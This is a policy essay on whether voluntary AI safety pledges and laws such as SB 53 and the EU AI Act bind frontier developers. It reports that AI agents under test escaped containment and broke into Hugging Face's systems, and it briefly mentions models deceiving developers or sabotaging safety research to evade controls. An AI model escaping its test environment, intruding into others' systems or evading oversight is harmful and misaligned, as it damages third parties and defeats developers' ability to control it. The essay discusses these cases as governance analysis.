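Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set levels of safeguards, with stricter ones for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level of safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

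The company followed the early policy fairly closely. In October 2024 it reviewed its own conduct and, to its credit, reported four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its history of the policy. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work.

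In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed another requirement, removing sophisticated insiders from the list of people its next level of security had to stop. It first applied that level to a model the same month. Anthropic's reason was that the dangers in question didn't depend on an employee stealing the weights. That may be correct, but the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion just as the rule began to apply.

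The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
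|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
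| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no promise to delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors at about its own level. Three can make a strong case that their models are safe, and the fourth can't. Anthropic has no clear lead, so its first promise to delay doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because it requires evidence about every competitor. It also wouldn't apply if the fourth company were careful but secretive, since Anthropic would lack the evidence.

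Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that models crossing its danger levels would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer call the risk low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It also said that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights described its highest standard of security as "currently not possible".

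The policy also argues on safety grounds that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

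This is close to the prediction by critics of voluntary codes that careful developers will come under pressure to drop their precautions. But Anthropic acted before the pressure had fully arrived, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". That seems right, because a promise to pause is useful mainly if it holds when the developer has strong reasons not to pause.

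In Anthropic's defence, it could have kept the old promise in name by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It says it rejected this option, and it published its reasoning at length. The new policy drops the old promise but requires public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate, and in November it postponed training its next model although no rule required it to. Dropping the pledge therefore didn't stop the company from showing restraint, but nobody can hold it to restraint that it never promised. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

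### How one careless rival loosens the rules for the others

Anthropic wasn't the first company to make its precautions depend on what its rivals did, and its own earlier policy already did so in part. Stelling and colleagues quote the 2025 version, which says that if competitors lack equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

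OpenAI put a similar clause in the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

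Google DeepMind and Meta also judge their models' risk against that of competitors' models. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it no longer applies once a rival's model makes that scenario possible.

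The companies reasonably argue that once a dangerous capability is freely available, another developer that withholds it may protect nobody and only lose customers to a careless competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Small increases in risk add up. Suppose a careless company releases a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Five other companies each have a policy that lets them release a model at most one percentage point riskier than the riskiest one already available. The first releases a model with a 6% risk, the next goes to 7%, and the fifth reaches 10%. All five have followed their policies, but the riskiest model on the market is now twice as likely to cause a disaster as the careless company's model.

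OpenAI's last condition would prevent this slide. A company that must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to can't go past 5%, however many others do the same. But it could still weaken its safeguards a lot, and it would judge for itself whether they were still stronger than the rival's. Such clauses would be much harder to abuse if an outside body decided whether a rival's release justified weaker safeguards.

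A company can also loosen its rules without mentioning a rival. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific danger thresholds, which the final version in August omitted. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The August version also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. They acknowledge that a company may have learned that its first version was badly designed, but they contrast xAI with Anthropic, which did explain its changes.

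The AI Safety Index's reviewers were harsher, saying that the four leading companies that weakened their pause pledges had been "moving goalposts". The Future of Life Institute has asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change.

### Telling people late

A promise to report incidents is worth little if the report arrives too late for anyone to act on it. In the 2026 case involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, the access took place in June but the notification came only in September. Had the agency known about the problem, it could have used those three months to close the gap and look for others like it.

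After a delay this long, the developer may have noticed what happened late because of poor monitoring, or it may have noticed earlier and kept quiet. A promise to report promptly covers only the second case. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know when the developer found out, and that date is usually in the developer's own records. California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents has the same weakness, because it runs from discovery and so gives more time to a developer that doesn't look very hard.

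### Two tests outside the safety pledges

Scorecards rely heavily on documents, but researchers can directly observe whether companies follow one unenforced norm. Since 1994, websites have used a small file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, should leave alone. The file does not block access, so it works only if operators program their crawlers to read and obey it.

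Taein Kim, Emily Wenger and colleagues at Duke University tested this in 2025 in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. They varied the robots.txt instructions in controlled steps and used their institution's web logs to follow 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions. Some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

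This fits the pattern in the pledges, where companies keep a norm more often when doing so requires little of them. The evidence is limited because it comes from one institution and a bot can give a false name. A crawler's operator may also see fetching a page a user has just asked for as different from collecting one for training. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, estimated that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but even on its figures most requests respected the file.

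The other test measured whether a code of ethics changes what individual developers decide. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each posing an ethical choice at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing. Those participants' answers did not differ observably from those of a control group.

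The experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 84 people, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more on a single yes-or-no question. The choices were also hypothetical. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that giving engineers a list of principles does much by itself. The company pledges could work even if no engineer reads them, because a manager can refuse to launch a model until a test is finished, and a journalist can ask why a promised report is missing.

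### Which promises companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises that are easy to keep, have results outsiders can see, and benefit the company. All sixteen White House signatories described their models' capabilities and joined a forum for sharing information. Companies are next most reliable when a promise has a deadline and a visible product. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, probably more than would have without a deadline.

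Companies have a poor documented record on promises about work that outsiders can't see, though they may have kept more of them than the record shows. There is almost no record for promises to give up a large advantage, because companies have tended to rewrite them before having to keep them. Visibility and low cost don't fully explain which promises companies keep. Rewards for people who report flaws are fairly cheap and work only if a company advertises them, yet half of the White House signatories scored zero on that commitment, perhaps because they didn't want outsiders looking for their mistakes.

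Who asks also matters. Companies answered a senator about twice as often as they answered a policy institute. If the senator's power explains that difference, then whether companies keep an unenforced promise may still depend on whether they believe someone could enforce it later.

### Whether the pledges caused the conduct

None of the audits shows that a pledge made a company do anything it wouldn't have done anyway. In March 2023, OpenAI published an account of outsiders attacking its GPT-4 model to find flaws. It deserves credit for that testing, but it didn't promise the White House that it would test models this way until four months later, so the pledge can't have caused the testing.

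Some companies that never signed the White House commitments also disclose information about their models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models, including two non-signatories, AI21 Labs and Writer. Anthropic, which signed early and scored 80.0% on the commitments, did not submit a report, so the Stanford team prepared one.

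A better study would score companies on the same questions before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that never signed, scored at the same times. Suppose signatories rose from 40% to 70% while the others rose from 35% to 55%. The signatories gained 30 points, but the others gained 20 without a pledge, so the pledge would explain about 10. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. Companies may sign because they already plan to improve, in which case 10 points would overstate the pledge's effect.

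Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons because its old policy required it to meet its own standard before launch. An auditor with access to internal records could check this by looking at when the work began, whether the launch waited for it, and whether anyone argued for going ahead without it. A memo showing that managers wanted to launch but held back because of the policy would be better evidence than any scorecard.

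The February 2026 rewrite is also a natural test of the old pledge. If Anthropic's safeguards weaken over the next year or two while those of comparable companies hold steady, the pledge probably helped keep them in place. If they don't weaken, the people who wrote the pledge may have mattered more than the pledge itself. The comparison won't be clean, because California's law took effect less than two months before the rewrite, and large developers now risk a fine if they break their own published frameworks.

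## Whether laws with penalties reach a developer that ignores best practice

A developer that breaks a pledge risks bad publicity, and one that breaks a law may also have to pay a penalty. If the developer cares only about money, it will obey the law when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it gains by ignoring the law, *F* is the penalty, and *p* is the chance that it ends up paying. The economist Gary Becker made this condition standard in 1968.

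California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. If skipping some safety tests let this developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, the gain would exceed California's maximum fine for one violation but not the EU's maximum.

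| Law | Greatest penalty for this developer | Share of yearly revenue | Chance of paying that would outweigh a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 3% | Anything above 8.3% |

These are maximums, and actual fines may be much lower. California scales its fines to the severity of the offence, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

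California's fine gives companies a good reason to carry out cheap duties but very little reason to hold back a profitable model. If a transparency report costs $200,000 to prepare, a developer that doesn't publish one loses money on average once its chance of paying the full $1 million fine is above 20%. The chance may well be that high, because anyone can notice a missing report.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

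A developer can break a rule more than once. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that fines under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars, depending on how severe a breach is and how long it lasts. If a court treated each day as a separate violation, a developer that was certain to pay would lose its $50 million gain after 50 days. If it had a one in five chance of paying, its expected fines would take 250 days to reach that amount. It is still unclear how courts will count violations.

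An order from the European Commission to take models off the market can cost more than a fine. If the same developer earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $1.25 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine.

Courts can also make a company hand over the profits it made by breaking a rule. A company with an even chance of getting away with it would still keep the profit half the time and otherwise end up where it started, so deterring it requires a further penalty. The condition becomes *p* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*, so with *p* at one half and a gain of $50 million, the penalty must be more than $50 million.

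Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts hold that directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. A manager who would drop a voluntary pledge to make $50 million may find it much harder to get the same plan past the company's lawyers once the pledge is a legal duty, even if the fine is trivial. Customers and employees may also take a court's finding more seriously than a campaigner's complaint. These effects are hard to measure, but they are the main reason to expect SB 53 to influence companies that could easily afford its fines.

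Delay favours the developer. A $600 million fine paid three years later costs the equivalent of about $395 million today for a company that discounts the future at 15% a year. A developer that expects to have an unbeatable lead by then would treat the cost as close to zero.

### How far SB 53 lets a developer set its own standard

SB 53's "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A large developer must follow its framework, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about its compliance. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, according to National Law Review.

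Most of these requirements hold a developer only to what it has written, so the act encourages vague wording, as unenforced pledges do. A developer whose framework commits it only to considering outside testing can legally skip the testing.

The chance of detection is also uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but its description of the act is fair. Even Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the act, said that it "does a little, not enough".

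Whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that they can win only court orders and legal fees. An engineer fired for reporting a skipped test might get her job back, but the act wouldn't give her damages for the time she was out of work. These limited remedies give employees little incentive to come forward, even though the state may need their evidence.

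California's attorney general's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the state must publish yearly reports on safety incidents and on what whistleblowers have told it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The reports will be anonymous and aggregated, so the public might learn that six serious incidents took place but not that one company was responsible for all six.

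### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which had been in force for less than six weeks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. The framework calls for extra safeguards against such models deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

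OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that any clarification should have come before the release.

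Outsiders would find this dispute difficult to resolve. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure a model's long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The company wrote the rule, picked the tests for the exception and judged the results. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write them clearly. But if they accepted any reasonable interpretation the developer offered, an ambiguous clause would barely protect the public.

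The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty had become public by early December, but this is little evidence of whether OpenAI complied, since investigations can take years. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of a company, which can choose and change its own plan as long as it is honest about it. He is right that the act requires little, but letting a company write its own rules also makes a violation hard to prove, because the company can usually find a reading under which it complied.

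### Audits in Illinois and registration in New York

The yearly audits in Illinois should make breaches easier to find. For example, an auditor could ask to see the developer's internal judgement that a model lacked long-range autonomy, and ask whether anyone disagreed with it. Suppose an audit raised the chance of finding a breach from 10% to 60%. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would rise from $100,000 to $600,000, still far below the $50 million gain in the earlier example. The evidence the audit produced would matter more than this increase if customers, insurers or a court could obtain it.

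New York requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Without a register, officials may not know whom the law covers, because they can't easily tell from outside how much computation a company has used. A company that has trained a large enough model but hasn't registered has broken a rule that needs almost no interpretation. The governor's office announced in December 2025 that New York will also give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

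Neither state has results yet, because New York's law isn't in force and the Illinois audits haven't begun. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also rely on developers' published frameworks. If those bills pass, more states will be able to punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one.

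Ziosi and colleagues studied how to put SB 53 into practice. They think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also say the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be. This may be the most important choice left, because requiring developers to specify each safeguard and its trigger would leave much less room for arguments like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Three people who worked on their report have since moved to OpenAI, Anthropic and the California office that receives incident reports. They know the subject well, but readers may want to keep these moves in mind.

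### Why the Hugging Face incident was a hard case

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the law on frontier models concerns what a developer must do when it releases one, but this break-in happened during a test, and one of the two models involved was not public.

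The incident also fits California's reporting rules awkwardly. According to National Law Review, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, and no such harm has come to light here. Other parts of the definition might apply, such as the part covering models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls. But if an agent broke into another company's servers and cost it millions of dollars without hurting anyone, the developer quite possibly would not have to report it to California.

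The first legal threats came from states without a frontier AI law. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve records on eleven subjects, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests of this kind until it could show that it was able to run them safely.

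A letter can't force a company to stop testing. Its demand for records has more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions in any later lawsuit. That matters here because OpenAI holds most of the logs that would show what it knew and when.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). By November, Bonta's office was complaining that the company hadn't answered its detailed questions. Even a developer that publicly promises to cooperate can slow an investigation, and one that doesn't care about its reputation could do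 so more openly.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed the incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also says the company's safety assurances were deceptive.

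OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures by late August, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. But a common practice can still be careless, and in 1932 a court held tugboat owners liable for not equipping their boats with radios even though few others did so.

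None of these press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53. If the state did leave the act out, it had good reasons. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI wrote in its framework, so it would work equally well against a developer that had never written one. Such a claim also allows wider remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

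The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, mandatory monitoring and secure testing, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). The fine is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Bonta says there were 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 at one violation each. If a court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

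Courts have sometimes counted a large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. The comparison with OpenAI is limited, because Johnson & Johnson had sent out brochures and other messages that a court could count one by one. Someone suing OpenAI would have to show that its statements about testing were similarly misleading, and how many people they reached.

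An old consumer law may therefore expose a developer to greater penalties than the new AI law does. But the case is a poor guide to how the law would apply to a secretive company, which would have given Bonta less evidence. Part of his complaint rests on OpenAI's own publications, including a research report on how hard it is to supervise capable models.

A developer can save money by hiding an incident if the fine for not reporting it is much smaller than the liability that reporting would bring. Suppose that reporting an incident is certain to lead to a lawsuit costing $100 million, while hiding it carries a 30% chance of discovery. If the incident is discovered, the developer pays the same $100 million plus a $1 million fine for not reporting. Hiding it then costs $30.3 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper only if the fine were more than $233 million. The state could also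 reduce liability for developers that report promptly, but victims would have reason to object if this reduced their compensation.

### The FTC investigation

The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The investigation became public on 30 September. The agency's powers don't depend on whether a company has joined a code or published a framework, so it could in principle investigate a developer that has done neither. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so a successful case would most likely end in an order.

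Breaking an FTC order can be expensive. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over its handling of users' privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking the order. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, three times the share that the EU can take under the AI Act. But the penalty came seven years after the order. A frontier developer could train and release dozens of models in that time, so an order would need early checks to do much good.

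### The EU's first inquiry

The European Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, but the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If twelve developers needed its attention at once, it could assign three people to each. The power to fine a company for refusing information partly makes up for the small staff, because it puts much of the work of explaining a model on the company that built it. A panel of outside scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supports the unit.

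Within about ten weeks, the Commission had used its power to ask questions. According to Punto Informatico, in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents their agents had caused, asking about safety, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. A request is much weaker than a fine, but it obliges the companies to answer, which the White House accord does not.

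The two companies may be able to argue that the act doesn't apply. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an escaped model is operating in the real world. However, the act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

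OpenAI's position is weaker for the model that was already public, since a company can't easily claim that a product on sale is exempt because the company was also testing it. The act also imposes at least one duty before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will cross 10^25 training operations, the level at which the act presumes that a model could pose systemic risks. That duty suggests that the act also covers what a model does before release.

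If unreleased models were exempt whatever they did, any developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have very few obligations to the EU. California's law is better on this point because it requires large developers to send the state their assessments of the risks from internal use.

### Developers that refuse the EU code

A company that refuses to sign the EU code, as Meta did, gains less than one that stayed out of the Seoul commitments, because the AI Act still applies to companies that don't sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to the Commission's list of signatories, so it must show in some other way that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright.

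In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it expects companies that have not signed the code to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and access, because the Commission will know less about how they work. When the Commission sets a fine, the act requires it to take account of any commitments the company has made in a code, which could count in a signatory's favour.

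This is a sensible way to handle a developer that won't join, because staying out leads to more scrutiny. It is less clear whether it works in practice. Punto Informatico reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, yet the October requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code. The seriousness of their incidents may explain the choice. But if companies that sign keep getting most of the questions, refusing to sign will start to look easier.

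### Which penalties or rulings would settle the question

The California lawsuit could establish that careless testing is unlawful whatever a developer has promised. To deter other developers, a court would have to order changes that OpenAI hadn't already announced, or impose a penalty clearly larger than the amount OpenAI saved by testing as it did. If OpenAI settled for a few million dollars, admitted no wrongdoing and listed only safeguards it already had, other developers would conclude that the risk is worth taking.

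A court needs to rule on a developer's ambiguous framework under SB 53. The size of the fine would hardly matter. If a judge held the developer to the stricter reading of its framework, every large developer in the state would have to review its own, and some would probably delete the firmer promises. A ruling for the developer would confirm that the act reaches mainly companies that publish nothing or lie outright.

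A constitutional case could also weaken disclosure laws. xAI has challenged a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to LawAI, xAI considers this information a trade secret and argues that forcing it to publish amounts to taking its property without compensation. That argument is weaker against SB 53 because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. But a broad victory for xAI would encourage companies to redact more and to challenge any state that objected.

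In Europe, a judgment that the AI Act covers an unreleased model once it escapes would close the largest gap that the Hugging Face incident revealed. But the clearest test of whether the law can reach a developer that ignores best practice would be a fine on one that had refused the code and then refused to answer questions. If DeepSeek ignored a request, the Commission fined it, and it then handed over its test results, that would be good evidence that penalties can work on a company that never accepted the norms behind them. If DeepSeek instead left the European market and its models stayed online for anyone to download, the fine would have deprived Europeans of a supplier without making the models any safer.

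## Whether many separate rule-makers leave gaps or close them

Some think separate authorities leave gaps that a developer can use, while others think each extra authority makes it harder to ignore them all. For example, a developer that pulls out of Europe to avoid a fine still has to deal with officials in Seoul, Delhi and Sacramento.

Long before AI, political scientists were arguing about whether separate rule-makers leave gaps or close them in trade and environmental policy. They use the term "regime complex", from a 2004 article by Kal Raustiala and David Victor, for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same issue, with none in charge of the others. The term is now the standard way to describe AI governance, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of an international body that China proposed in 2025. That study builds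 on an earlier survey, which classified more than a hundred institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with little division of labour. The limited division of labour could mean that institutions duplicate each other's work, or that one can step in when another fails.

Few experts expect a single global authority to replace the many separate rule-makers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many people foresaw overlapping institutions for particular uses of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* warns that a global system may be a long way off.

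### Two readings of a patchwork

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Fragmentation and the Future*, asked whether international AI governance should stay fragmented or move to one central body. They concluded that the answer depends on how well the central body is designed, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Much of their evidence comes from older treaties, which their conference paper *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) describes in detail.

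Some of that history counts against fragmentation. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The treaty was therefore promoting what climate negotiators were trying to reduce, and the conflict took decades to fix. Separate forums also need separate staff, travel and reports, which small countries and campaign groups can't always afford. And governments can take an issue to whichever forum suits them, a practice known as forum shopping, which powerful states do best. The United States and other rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one international body to another until the rules were in the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries.

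Central bodies have their own problems. They can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, there may be no other body to take over. Supporters of what the economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority work at different scales, add that separate authorities can try different rules and copy the ones that work.

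Cihon and colleagues were writing about states and treaties, and their argument changes somewhat when applied to companies. A state that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join, but a company that sells in a country is subject to its laws whether or not it agrees. The company can challenge the law, stay out of the market, move some of its activities elsewhere, or sell a safer version where the rules are strict and a less safe one where they are not. Arranging a business so that the weakest available rules apply is called regulatory arbitrage.

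Each authority may also wait for another to act, a problem that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that all authorities benefit equally if one of them investigates a developer, and that investigating takes resources worth a fifth of that benefit. Each then investigates only if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that nobody else will. In equilibrium, that chance is exactly 20%. With two authorities, each stays idle 20% of the time, so the chance that neither acts is 4%. With ten, each stays idle about 84% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 17%.

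The result reverses if each authority has its own duty to act and decides without considering the others. If each has an independent 20% chance of investigating, none investigates 64% of the time with two authorities but only 11% of the time with ten. So whether more authorities help depends a good deal on whether their officials feel responsible for their own citizens or regard the problem as somebody else's.

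### When one strict market changes the product everywhere

Under the Brussels effect, a company follows one large market's strict rules everywhere because running two versions costs more. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tried to predict where the EU's draft AI Act would have this effect. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they sell abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law.

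Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in a market with strict rules, and complying there costs $100 million. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would lose it another $150 million in sales. The table gives the cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, for a rule that requires a separate training run (an extra $200 million) and for one that can be met by filtering based on the user's location (an extra $10 million).

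| Choice | Separate training run | Location filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the strict market | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sell two versions | 300 | 110 |
| Sell the strict version everywhere | 250 | 250 |

In the first case the developer does best to sell the strict version to everyone, and in the second to treat customers differently. A large market keeps the developer from leaving, but that alone doesn't protect anyone outside that market.

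Siegmann and Anderljung reasoned similarly. They thought a *de facto* effect was likely for some general-purpose models, especially if compliance required changes early in development, such as different training. They thought outright bans were generally unlikely to have this effect, since a ban only removes a product from the EU. They expected the act to influence laws most in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought it was much less likely to directly influence US federal law, but that California might copy parts of it.

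### How the prediction has fared

*How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the act. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, which comes to about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari says these companies have no legal obligation to follow the act, but also explains that it applies to foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU. Many of the 96 may therefore be describing a law that binds them. A citation also doesn't show that a company complies, since citing a law is much easier than obeying it.

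Another test is whether developers abandon the EU. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across both markets to regulation, mostly data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. The developers didn't delay or withhold any public release in either market in the first five months of 2026. So they usually stay in the EU, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected, though the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules on AI models during this period. The study also doesn't show whether Americans get the same safeguards as Europeans.

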